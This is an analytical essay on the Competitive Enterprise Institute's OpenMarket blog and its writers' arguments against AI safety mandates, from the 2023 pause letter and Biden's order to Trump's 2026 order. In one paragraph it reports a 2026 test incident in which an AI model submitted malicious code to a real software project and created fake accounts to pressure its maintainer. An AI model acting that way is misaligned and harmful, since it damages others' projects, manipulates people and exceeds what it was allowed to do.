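# The Competitive Enterprise Institute's OpenMarket blog and its opposition to AI regulation

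## The institute, its blog and the people who write there about AI

OpenMarket is the blog of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, D.C. The site now calls it The Open Market Blog. Most posts are short commentaries on federal regulation, on subjects from dishwashers to bank mergers, but a handful of contributors also write about artificial intelligence. They oppose AI safety mandates, meaning legal duties placed on AI developers to prevent harm, such as licensing, testing, audits or reporting. They have argued this in response to the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of the most powerful systems, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and state AI bills. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CEI's influence on Republican technology policy, if any, is much harder to establish than its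 writers' views.

Fred L. Smith Jr. started CEI in his kitchen in March 1984, with his wife Fran Smith and Cesar Conda as the other founding board members, according to the institute's chronology, *CEI Full History*. Its stated principles are limited government, free enterprise and individual liberty. Smith's successor as president, Lawson Bader, wrote in a fundraising letter, *Donate to CEI*, that Smith wanted a "full-service" organization with an activist's ability to "market, cajole, and litigate" its findings into policy. CEI won a federal appeals court ruling against a fuel-economy standard for cars in 1992 and lost a Supreme Court challenge to health insurance subsidies in 2015. Kent Lassman, president since 2016, previously spent eight years at a Washington public affairs firm, advising clients on subjects including telecommunications, privacy and biotechnology.

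CEI has fought climate regulation since the 1990s. It sent staff to the Kyoto negotiations in 1997 and ran television advertisements in 2017 urging Trump to leave the Paris Agreement. EBSCO's reference entry *Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)* describes the institute as denying the scientific consensus on warming. Instead of emission limits, its analysts have recommended making poor societies rich enough to withstand extreme weather. CEI's writers on AI similarly argue for increasing wealth rather than imposing restrictions.

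### Money and donors

The institute has grown quickly recently. In the year to 30 September 2025 it took in $12.85 million and spent $9.11 million, according to Siviq's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a profile built from the Form 990 that most American tax-exempt organizations file each year. Its revenue was $8.84 million the year before and $5.35 million in 2011, the first year for which ProPublica's *Competitive Enterprise Institute* gives figures. CEI reported 53 employees in the latest filing, and their pay and benefits made up more than 60 percent of spending. It paid outside lobbyists only $43,302, but that figure excludes the time of CEI's own staff, so we can infer little from it about how often they talk to Congress.

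Nearly all of CEI's income comes from gifts, and American law does not require a nonprofit of this kind to disclose its donors to the public. In *Research Independence*, a statement on its website, CEI says that its supporters are individuals, businesses and foundations who share its values and policy priorities, that it accepts no government funding, and that its policy experts direct its work independently. The statement does not include donors' names or the amounts they gave, so outsiders would need other evidence to verify CEI's independence.

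Some of that evidence comes from grantmaking foundations, which must report whom they pay. Grantable's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, which compiles such filings, records $24.2 million in grants from 75 funders between 2021 and 2024. DonorsTrust gave the most, $7.6 million, followed by Vanguard Charitable with $5.5 million. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor pays money in and recommends a recipient, and the filing lists the fund as the giver. The public therefore cannot identify the original donors of more than half the money in Grantable's total. The Sarah Scaife Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust, two conservative foundations, gave $1.9 million each. CEI's chairman, Richard Tren, has worked for the Searle trust as a program officer, according to his biography on CEI's "About" page.

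Corporate money has a longer and better-known history at CEI. DeSmog's *Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI)*, a profile on a website critical of climate skeptics, says ExxonMobil gave at least $2.1 million from 1997 until it reportedly stopped in 2006. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, CEI's 2004 twentieth-anniversary program attributed 31 percent of revenue to corporations and 52 percent to foundations.

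The evidence of funding from technology companies is thinner and dates from 2019. Friedman and Tabuchi (2019), in *Following the Money That Undermines Climate Science*, a New York Times newsletter, reported that the program for a CEI gala listed Google and Amazon among the sponsors. Amazon had given $15,000, and its spokeswoman said the money would "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests." Google's manager for outreach sat on the host committee, though the company said that sponsorship did not mean endorsing CEI's whole agenda. Lassman replied that CEI asks for support from those who "share our values." A few months later, Perez and Zelina (2019), in *Facebook, Google, Amazon are ramping up their secretive influence campaigns in D.C.*, added Facebook to the list of funders, but without amounts, because neither Google nor Facebook disclosed them.

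All this happened three years before ChatGPT, and we can't tell from it what any AI developer has paid CEI since. It also doesn't show that CEI holds its opinions because of the money. CEI was campaigning against antitrust law in 1986, long before Google or Amazon existed, and one of its early posts on AI regulation, from July 2023, attacked big technology firms for asking to be regulated. A company that dislikes antitrust suits would have had reason enough to sponsor a dinner for people who already agreed with it.

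### The blog as an outlet

The 2026 masthead of CEI's *The Open Market Blog* lists Lassman as publisher and Ryan Young, an economist at the institute, as managing editor. It also lists an assistant managing editor, two associate editors and fifteen contributors, including Young. Jeremy Lott was still managing editor in November 2025.

A typical post has one named author and a subject tag, and opens by reacting to news such as a court ruling, a new rule or a hearing. Authors often write in the first person and do not hide their irritation. Young contributes a weekly tally of new federal regulations, which in 2023 ran under the title "This week in ridiculous regulations," and Richard Morrison introduces each episode of the institute's podcast. Other posts in October 2023 covered subjects as varied as the autoworkers' strike, the Pope's letter on climate change and the funding of the Consumer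 Financial Protection Bureau, but at least twelve of the thirty posts from that month's listing dealt with energy, climate policy or household appliances.

CEI's blog posts are easy to confuse with its other publications because the same people write them. On its home page, CEI separates the blog from its research papers, regulatory comments, coalition letters, congressional testimony and legal briefs. A research paper, such as *Rules for Robots* on the governance of AI, develops an argument at length. A press release offers reporters a quick reaction from a named expert. A regulatory comment is a formal submission to a federal agency on a rule it has proposed. The comment goes into the public docket, and the agency has to respond to the significant points raised there. Several organizations sign a coalition letter, so it is weaker evidence of what any one CEI author believes. Some CEI authors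 also write columns elsewhere, notably for Forbes, and CEI links to these from its site.

CEI staff often use the blog to publicize their other work. On 11 October 2023 James Broughel opened a post for general readers by saying that he and his colleague John Berlau had sent a comment letter that week to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Young has written posts that begin "Over at The Hill" and summarize articles he and a co-author published in that newspaper. Counting every post as a separate intervention on AI would therefore count some of CEI's interventions twice.

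### How much of it concerns AI

In June 2026 the blog's archive had about 560 pages of thirty posts each, or roughly 16,800 posts. Only a small share are about AI. The page for 20 June to 5 July 2023, when Congress was already debating whether to license AI developers, has one AI title and four posts marking the 300th anniversary of Adam Smith's birth. The page for 2 to 24 October 2023, just before Biden's executive order, has two AI titles, both by Broughel, or three counting Berlau's post on an SEC proposal about predictive data analytics. The page for 28 April to 13 May 2025 has one AI title and four about tariffs.

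That makes four or five posts in ninety, about one in twenty, or roughly two a month at the blog's pace over those weeks. The ninety posts are only about half of one percent of the archive, none dates from 2026, and the three pages were not chosen at random. Even in a random sample, four hits in ninety would be compatible with a true share between about 2 and 11 percent. Counting titles also misses any discussion of AI inside a podcast or weekly roundup. Still, the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for AI to have been one of the blog's main subjects in 2023 or 2025.

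Of the four clear cases, two are tagged "Innovation," one "Financial Regulation" and one "Consumer Product Safety." CEI's main menu of policy areas has headings for chemical risk, transportation (which includes aviation) and housing finance, but none for AI. Its writers come to AI from other fields of regulation and apply the methods of those fields to it.

### The writers

James Broughel, who wrote two of those four posts, is the group's regulatory economist. Before joining CEI as a senior fellow, he worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, and he has also been a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a Forbes contributor, according to The Org's *James Broughel*. He studies the costs of rules, including AI safety rules, and whether those costs themselves cause harm. In June 2023, for instance, he posted on the "lethal impact"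 of rising energy prices, and in April 2025 he called for closing a chemical risk program at the Environmental Protection Agency.

It is unclear whether Broughel is still at CEI. A staff list from about mid-2025 includes him as a senior fellow. He is not on the blog's 2026 masthead, but he was also missing from the 2025 masthead when he was certainly posting, so his absence proves little.

Clyde Wayne Crews, who holds a regulatory studies fellowship named after CEI's founder, studies the growth of government. He writes *Ten Thousand Commandments*, a yearly survey of the number and cost of federal regulations that CEI first published in 1996. He also writes about "regulatory dark matter", his term for guidance documents, memoranda, bulletins and other agency papers that are not formally rules but businesses feel bound to follow. The idea fits AI well because much federal AI policy has come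 from executive orders and agency guidance instead of statutes. Crews was defending Google against calls for antitrust enforcement as early as 2011. He remains on the masthead in 2026.

Jessica Melugin directs CEI's Center for Technology and Innovation (as of August 2026) and is the only one of the three main writers whose job is technology policy. She has long worked in the field, and co-edited a CEI guide to technology issues for members of Congress in 2001. She covers antitrust, innovation and online speech, and tends to write more about bills and the balance of power between the federal and state governments than about the economics of risk. In a May 2025 post, she welcomed a House committee's proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

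Three others have written about AI less often. Alex Reinauer, a research fellow, covers antitrust and technology companies. In *New Mexico's infinite money glitch* (4 November 2026), he discussed a $25 billion penalty that a state court had imposed on Meta. Berlau, CEI's director of finance policy, came to write about AI because of the SEC's proposal, not out of interest in the technology itself. Zachary Wood wrote the July 2023 post against big technology firms. In the ten days before that post, he also wrote about inflation and a bill to cut federal regulation. By mid-2025 he was no longer on CEI's staff list.

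## The general argument against AI safety mandates, and the 2023 pause letter

Most CEI commentary on AI responds to a particular bill or order. Broughel makes the general case in *Rules for Robots*, a twenty-page research paper from 2023, which he summarized on the blog on 19 October that year in *It’s time to bring reason to emotional AI debates*. CEI's press release, *‘Rules for Robots’ report offers framework for AI regulation*, gave the paper's aim as "heading off a fear-driven rush to regulate." Broughel complained that people were calling for licenses, new agencies and a research pause before anyone had shown what problem these would solve. He called this "ready, fire, aim" rulemaking, a phrase he took from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. His colleague Melugin (2023) had used the phrase in August in a Fox News column, *We need to avoid a ‘ready,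 fire, aim!’ approach to AI regulation*.

Broughel accepts that new AI rules will sometimes be necessary, where current law is inadequate and markets fail badly. He takes fraud, data security and discrimination seriously as present problems, but thinks existing law can handle many of them.

### The four-step test

Broughel's test first requires a regulator to show that a problem exists. He means a market failure, where consumers or businesses have a need that someone could meet at an acceptable price but nobody does, usually because people lack information or can't coordinate. The regulator has to show, with more than a few striking examples, that the failure is severe or systemic, then explain its cause and supply evidence for the explanation. Suppose a facial recognition system misidentifies people of one race more often than others. Ordering auditors to correct each mistake would be like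 mopping a wet floor under a leaky roof, Broughel says, if the cause is training data that underrepresents some groups.

The second step is to define the desired outcome in measurable terms and choose in advance the data that will show whether the rule is working. The third is to list alternatives, starting with no action, then deregulation, industry codes, voluntary standards and existing law, before any new mandate. For self-driving car safety, Broughel lists nine options, including liability law and a federal incident database. A regulator who compared only versions of mandatory pre-deployment testing would have considered too few alternatives.

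The last step is to rank the alternatives. Cost-benefit analysis measures everything in dollars, while cost-effectiveness analysis finds the cheapest way to reach a given goal. Risk-risk analysis compares the dangers a rule removes with those it creates. For example, a rule that raises energy prices can harm people's health, and the resulting deaths may offset some or all of the lives the rule was meant to save.

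Broughel draws these steps from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, and from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analyzing regulations. He calls the principles "well agreed-upon," though he admits that regulators follow them inconsistently. The principles were written for agencies, but Broughel wants Congress and international bodies to follow them too. That is a much larger demand, because legislators often have to decide what counts as a problem before any agency has the authority to study it.

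He also places the burden of proof on those who want to regulate before harm occurs. This fits awkwardly with his third step. "No policy action" is the first of his nine options for self-driving cars, and he says each option needs a supporting theory and evidence. By that standard, someone who favors leaving AI developers alone also needs a theory and evidence.

### Waiting for evidence

The first step is hardest when the harm has not happened yet. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons for regulating the most capable models before harm occurs. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so developers may not know what a model can do when they release it. Nobody can reliably prevent people from misusing a released model. Capabilities also spread when others copy, steal or reproduce a model, and no regulator can then recall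 it. Proof of serious harm might therefore arrive too late to be useful. Broughel cites this paper three times as an example of proposals for licensing and testing, but he does not answer its argument.

Developers hold much of the evidence about what their models can do. If regulators must prove a problem before requiring reports, they have to do it without the information those reports would provide. Broughel laments that policymakers have "very little information at their disposal" and asks academics to produce more. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) instead called for transparent reporting requirements for the most advanced systems. Broughel could accept some version of this, since he considers disclosure a milder form of regulation, though he warns that it can become burdensome if it brings intrusive audits or exposes trade secrets.

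He prefers a wait-and-see policy. He concedes that this "may not work for existential risks," meaning risks to humanity's survival, but expects early signs of trouble before a catastrophe.

Two incidents in July 2026 may be such signs. One involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The other occurred during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. An Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October 2026, in "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident," that no harm resulted.

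It is unclear whether the July incidents would pass step one. They actually happened, so it is no longer fair to say that the case for regulation rests "entirely on speculation," as Broughel said of many proposals in 2023. But two incidents are close to what he would call anecdotal. European law has a similar gap. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the EU's AI Act counts an incident as "serious" if it leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the last category could plausibly cover the Hugging Face incident. A standard based on completed harm will miss most near misses, which are the least harmful warnings anyone is likely to get. I think the July incidents are a good argument for requiring developers to report such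 events, but a weaker one for licensing, since they don't show that a license would have prevented anything.

Broughel also assumed there was time, describing advanced AI in October 2023 as "potentially still years away." Melugin wrote that people did not yet need to be immediately concerned about existential threats and that "assumedly, we'll have learned more about safeguards" by the time they did. Three years have passed. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Broughel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can match or exceed human capabilities "across a wide range of activities," and by that loose definition AGI is hard to call remote. His estimate was reasonable when he made it, but it no longer does much to support waiting.

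### Lessons from Kyoto

Broughel treats existential risk separately because cost-benefit analysis works badly there. Even a small chance of saving humanity can seem to justify almost any cost. He compares this to "Pascal's mugging," a thought experiment in which someone persuades you to hand over money by promising an enormous reward that you consider very unlikely but not impossible. He insists on empirical evidence that the danger exists and that the proposed policy would reduce it.

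Broughel takes his framework from a 1997 chapter by CEI founder Fred Smith in a CEI book about the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty. Smith divided the questions about a risk into scientific, economic and political ones. Applying these to AGI, Broughel asks whether it is feasible, how bad the risk would be, and whether policy could achieve the desired outcome at a reasonable cost. The answers determine whether to choose prevention or resilience. Prevention uses top-down rules to stop the harm. Resilience relies on markets, which make society richer and so better able to cope with many kinds of harm, including unforeseen ones.

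The possible answers produce eight scenarios:

| Is AGI feasible? | How bad is the risk? | Can policy achieve the outcome? | Broughel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | At high cost | Either |
| Yes | Existential | At low cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | At high cost | Either |
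| Yes | Moderate | At low cost | Either |
| Yes | Benign | No policy needed | Resilience |

Resilience wins four scenarios, prevention wins none outright, and four remain open. Broughel concludes that, "if anything," resilience should be the default.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the count. In two of the four scenarios where resilience is the better strategy, there is nothing to prevent, because AGI is either impossible or harmless. In the other two, prevention cannot work. Broughel has shown only that we shouldn't try to prevent a harm that doesn't exist or can't be prevented, and I doubt that any supporter of AI safety mandates disagrees. People actually argue about the four scenarios he leaves open.

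The score also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, even if nothing about AI changes. If we merge "high cost" and "low cost," there are six scenarios and resilience wins four, or 67 percent. If we divide existential risk into deliberate misuse and loss of control, there are eleven scenarios and resilience wins five, or 45 percent.

Whether a preventive policy is worthwhile depends on how likely each scenario is and how much is at stake in it. Suppose a policy costs C and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by d, and the catastrophe would cost L. On average, the policy is worth having if d × L is greater than C. If L is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, lowering the probability by one percentage point is worth $1 trillion. The number of rows in a table doesn't affect the calculation. A risk of one in a hundred is also not a case of Pascal's mugging, which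 depends on probabilities so small that we would ordinarily ignore them. The answer therefore depends largely on whether the risk from AI is one in a hundred or one in a billion, and Broughel gives no estimate.

Broughel also asks whether prevention is feasible but never asks the same about resilience. He defines existential harm as widespread and irreversible, and wealth does little to help people recover from irreversible harm. It might still pay for better defenses beforehand, such as vaccines or secure software. But if those defenses would fail and a preventive policy would work at low cost, prevention should clearly be the better choice in that scenario.

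Broughel's better argument for leaving these scenarios open is that prevention can backfire, so d in the formula might be negative. He gives the example of European regulation of genetically modified crops, which delayed golden rice, a source of vitamin A, by as much as ten years on some estimates and led to deaths. His main objection to the precautionary principle, the rule that an activity should be restricted until it is shown to be safe, is that restrictions have victims too, though they are harder to identify.

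Broughel is also more moderate than the table suggests. He writes that when risks are existential, "extreme solutions can sometimes make sense," including bans and strict licensing. He would accept legal limits on access to AI software likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. In the blog post, he says precautionary measures are "sometimes warranted," but he leaves out the pathogen example and the eight scenarios, and presents market-based resilience as the default.

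The Kyoto comparison is weak evidence for resilience. Broughel cites a 2013 post on the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That to say the United States stayed out of the treaty and roughly met its emissions target anyway. The target was 7 percent below the 1990 level, but US emissions in 2012 were still above the 1990 level.

### The pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, according to *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The pause never happened. Six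 months later the work was "still charging ahead," although the debate had deepened public unease about AI, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). By then the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

The R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause* appeared the week after the letter and called instead for a pause on "dystopian AI thinking." CEI's documented response came later in the year. Melugin mentioned the proposal in her August column as a sign that expertise in a field does not bring an understanding of "the perils of regulation." Broughel discussed the proposal at more length in *Rules for Robots*.

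Broughel thought the proposal failed the first step of his test. He wrote that the signers assumed more computing power meant more risk, and that there was little evidence for this. But the request that Reason quotes was about systems "more powerful than GPT-4," which refers to what models can do. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability. A more capable model is not always more dangerous, but it can generally help a malicious user with more things, which is all the signers needed to claim. A stronger objection under Broughel's own test would have been that the signers did not show that six months was long enough to make anything safer.

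Broughel also doubted that the signers were serious, since Elon Musk had signed and then launched an AI company. This doubt has some basis in Musk's case, since he said in June 2023 that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree" to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). But his remark is weak evidence about the other signers. Someone can also sincerely want every laboratory to stop and still decide to compete when none of them does, which is why the signers asked for a collective pause.

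Broughel's most important objection was that a pause would restrain the careful companies that obeyed it and might give the advantage to hostile states, terrorists or criminal hackers. He had developed the idea in June in a Forbes column, *How Regulating AI Could Empower Bad Actors*, written in response to a House bill for a national AI commission. In it, he called companies like Microsoft and Google perhaps "the best chance we have" of a flourishing and ethical AI industry, and warned that others might be developing AI in secret.

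The signers had anticipated part of this by asking for a verifiable pause that covered all the key actors. Broughel could fairly answer that they had no means of verifying anything in China, let alone in a secret laboratory. But a six-month pause would give a rival the lead only if that rival were less than six months behind. This was a reasonable worry about competing companies and perhaps about China. It was much less plausible for North Korea or a terrorist group, the examples Broughel gives, because training a model beyond GPT-4 took enormous numbers of specialized chips. He suggests that such groups might steal the technology instead, but a pause at the leading laboratories would leave less for them to steal.

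Broughel's objection is stronger against a long or permanent ban, which would give rivals time to catch up. Its strength depends on how far behind those rivals are and whether governments could detect large training runs abroad. He offers no evidence on either point.

### The charge of regulatory capture

CEI's writers were also suspicious of AI companies that asked for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). Seven weeks later Zachary Wood replied on OpenMarket with the post *Big tech firms pushing AI regulation are not seeking the public interest*.

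In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel warns of regulatory capture, which occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Large companies have access to regulators and can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue than a start-up can. He argues that a license to develop AI would therefore keep out competitors, much as occupational licensing keeps people out of many jobs, often with little gain in quality or safety. He says open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, would suffer most, and suggests that hurting them "may be" the main purpose of such proposals.

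CEI was far from alone in this. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned in June 2023 of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors," according to Fortune (2023). Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he had his own commercial interest. Altman had told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but that they would still need "to comply with things."

The industry's later behavior is a problem for the theory. When California's SB 1047 proposed documentation and review requirements for the largest AI companies, large parts of the tech industry fought it "with all their might," according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. If safety mandates mainly benefited large firms, we would expect more of those firms to have welcomed the bill. Asking Congress for regulation in general terms may earn a company goodwill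 without committing it to any particular rule. Companies can also use their influence to get weak rules or none, which is regulatory capture too, but CEI's writers on AI concentrate on the kind that produces more regulation.

A rule may be worth having even if a company would profit from it, but the company's motive is a reason to examine the details. Broughel makes constructive suggestions here, including different requirements for firms of different sizes and registration instead of licensing. He would treat any licensing proposal with "extreme skepticism" unless its advocates could show a clear path to success, flexibility for small businesses and open-source developers, and an easy way to repeal it, such as an expiry date. A law that applied only to the few companies training the largest models would partly meet these conditions, since it would exempt most start-ups, but it could still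 discourage a growing company from crossing the threshold.

The worry about capture also conflicts with the worry about bad actors, since the first holds that regulation protects the leading American companies from competition and the second that it holds them back. Broughel acknowledged this in his October post, writing that the two effects "work in the opposite direction" because limits on the most capable models would hurt large companies, while licenses and audits would help them. The two objections are consistent if each is applied only to its own kind of measure, but a critic who uses both against the same bill has to say which effect is larger.

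## Federal measures: from Biden's executive order to Trump's

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven days after Broughel summarized his four-step test on OpenMarket. The order placed its main legal duty on companies developing "dual-use foundation models," large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, lists examples of such dangers, including helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

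The Commerce Department had 90 days to make these companies report their training plans, their safety test results, who held their model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), and how those weights were protected. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to help the government influence private production in wartime. Developers did not need a license to release a model.

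Much of the rest assigned work to federal agencies. For instance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for testing advanced models, and the Energy Department had to plan tools for checking whether a model could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

Broughel attacked the order the next day in a Forbes column, *Biden's New AI Executive Order Is Regulation Run Amok*. Newsmax later quoted him calling the order "the biggest policy mistake of my lifetime," according to CEI's *AI Not Science Fiction and Can Wreck Our Lives*. In a statement that Abbott (2023) quoted in *The Biden Executive Order on AI*, he compared the order to ethanol mandates, which he said had raised food prices around the world without reducing greenhouse gases. This language is extravagant, since the order's main requirement for developers was to file reports.

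Some of Broughel's specific objections were stronger. He warned that companies might test their models less if they had to share the results with the government. This concern is consistent with the order, which required companies to report test results but did not plainly require them to run tests. Requiring tests would be the obvious fix, but Broughel would presumably have objected to that even more.

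Broughel was less accurate when he wrote that the order "simply assumes" that computing power and the number of parameters are the right measures of risk. The order's definition depends mainly on what a model can do, and Commerce was supposed to replace the 10²⁶ figure and keep the criteria up to date. Still, the definition also includes a minimum of "tens of billions of parameters," and the order doesn't explain why 10²⁶ was the right place to start. Broughel also complained that companies would have to "turn over proprietary AI data." They did not have to hand over model weights, though their training plans and test results could well include trade secrets.

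Broughel's legal objection is harder to dismiss. Biden justified the reporting duty as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," but collecting test results is different from securing wartime supplies. Broughel acknowledged that Trump had already stretched the same law to buy ventilators during the pandemic.

CEI also reposted a National Review article, *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators*. The article argued that officials can't know enough to anticipate the risks of a changing technology, that the government's buying power would distort what companies built, and that the order would hold back American firms but not foreign ones. The last argument overlooks part of the order, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models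 on their machines. Those rules would not have covered a Chinese company using its own data center.

The National Review author also objected that Biden had bypassed Congress, and warned that courts might strike down the resulting rules under the "major questions" doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding matters of great economic or political importance. This was a reasonable prediction about rules that agencies had yet to write, such as the compulsory security guidelines Biden wanted for critical infrastructure, but a weak argument against NIST's voluntary guidelines. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the administration's reason for bypassing Congress, which was that Congress could not agree on legislation. This explains why Biden fell back on his executive powers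 but does not show that doing so was lawful.

Defenders of the order have a better reply to Broughel, which is that the order's reports, testing guidelines and evaluation tools were largely ways of getting the evidence he wanted. Even Abbott, who quoted Broughel with approval and wanted much of the order withdrawn, did not object to its safety and security section. He thought the national defense provisions might be well-grounded and said he was not qualified to judge them. His complaints were about antitrust, labor and civil rights.

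Both of the articles that CEI promoted ran in other publications. There is little sign of a campaign against the order on OpenMarket itself.

### The SEC's rule on predictive analytics

OpenMarket paid closer attention to a rule for a single industry. In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to identify conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology, including AI, and to eliminate or neutralize them. For example, a trading app might nudge customers to trade more often because the firm earns money on each trade. According to *Conflicts of Interest and Conflicting Interests* (Ali, 2023), the SEC feared that AI could hurt more investors more quickly than ever before. Critics replied that firms would have to give up almost all technology when advising clients.

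In a comment letter dated 10 October, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, Broughel and Berlau (2023) applied Broughel's four steps to the SEC's proposal. The SEC's main example of harm was an adviser that advertised "no fee" automated portfolios but allegedly kept part of clients' money in cash because this guaranteed revenue for an affiliate. Broughel and Berlau dismissed the case as an anecdote. They could have added that it came from an enforcement action, so the SEC had pursued the adviser under existing law.

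They conceded that the SEC had cited studies linking frequent trading to lower returns, and had shown that some trading apps appear to use techniques from the gambling industry. But they said that nobody had shown predictive technology was the main cause, and that the SEC had not defined how much trading was "excessive." They also argued that only investors know their true preferences, and sometimes not even they do, so there can be "no definitive proof" that an app has led people to act against their own wishes. If that is right, the SEC could never have met the first step of the test on this point, and asking for better data was pointless.

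The letter is more convincing on costs. The SEC expected firms to spend about $460 million at the start and $230 million a year afterward, with initial costs of $11,150 for a firm with simple technology and $156,100 for one with complex technology. The agency put no figure on the benefits, and it listed six alternatives, including standardized disclosure, without estimating the cost of any of them. Even without measuring the benefits, it could have calculated that they would have to exceed $230 million a year to outweigh the costs. Broughel and Berlau did not consider whether investors might be losing that much.

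Broughel's post the next day, *The SEC’s misguided attempt to regulate AI*, was blunter than the letter. He wrote that the SEC had "no rigorous empirical evidence" of concrete harm beyond a few anecdotes, and he did not mention the studies. He also described the rule as requiring firms to eliminate conflicts, without mentioning that firms could neutralize them instead.

He ended by urging the SEC to withdraw the proposal. The SEC withdrew it and thirteen other proposed rules in June 2025, as Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes. The SEC's notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), left the agency free to propose new rules on the subject. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* attributed the withdrawals to the new administration's priorities.

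### Trump's first year back

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The Washington Times (2025) quoted praise from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, but nothing from CEI. CEI's writers welcomed the change of direction that July, when they reviewed the White House's AI Action Plan.

The plan was meant to speed up innovation, build data centers and power supplies, and promote American AI abroad. In the press release *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*, Melugin called it "a mixed bag." She liked its resistance to state regulation and its review of Federal Trade Commission (FTC) actions that might discourage investment in AI. But she thought the administration was too confident that it could predict which projects deserved money. Crews objected to subsidizing AI exports through the Export-Import Bank and to giving NIST and the Department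 of Homeland Security larger roles, which he warned would be "exploitable by tomorrow's progressives." Ryan Young called the export policies corporate welfare. Paige Lambermont, who covers energy, welcomed faster permits for data centers but wanted Congress to relax environmental law for everyone.

This criticism of a Republican White House came on the day it released the plan. Melugin and Crews were gentler about the administration's campaign against "woke" AI. Melugin called it "a reasonable course correction," though she asked who would distinguish bias from a minority opinion, and Crews thought it "great." The administration planned to enforce it through federal contracts. The National Review article that CEI promoted in 2023 had condemned Biden for using the government's buying power the same way.

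CEI made its most specific requests later in 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which federal rules were hindering AI. Reinauer and Melugin responded with *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*. Their first priority was federal preemption of state AI laws, but most of the comment is about antitrust.

They wanted the FTC and the Justice Department to review the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which Trump's own FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had decided to keep. The guidelines measure market concentration by adding up the squares of all the firms' market shares, and they lowered the threshold for a suspect merger to 1,800. Reinauer and Melugin said that neither case law nor established economics supported the change, but the agencies had used the same threshold from 1982 until 2010. Their evidence would also probably have failed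 Broughel's test. The comment quotes academics and former officials who expected the guidelines to deter investment, but it does not name an AI merger that the guidelines stopped.

The other request was for new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In December 2024, the agencies had withdrawn the 2000 guidelines without replacing them. CEI asked for a 90-day comment period and public hearings before anyone drafted new ones. New guidelines could help with safety, because AI developers might hesitate to share information about dangerous models if they feared an antitrust suit. A 2014 policy statement reassures companies that share information about traditional cybersecurity threats, but Reinauer and Melugin considered it too narrow for AI.

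### The June 2026 order and "misalignment by design"

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review process for advanced models. It does not require approval before release, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance expressed relief at this in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026). The government could get access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System."

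CEI responded the same day with a press release, *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. Melugin said the order "wisely stops short" of mandatory licensing. Crews also credited the administration for this but disliked the government's role in identifying "frontier" models and choosing "trusted partners." He warned that voluntary cooperation could turn into "an unofficial system of AI governance."

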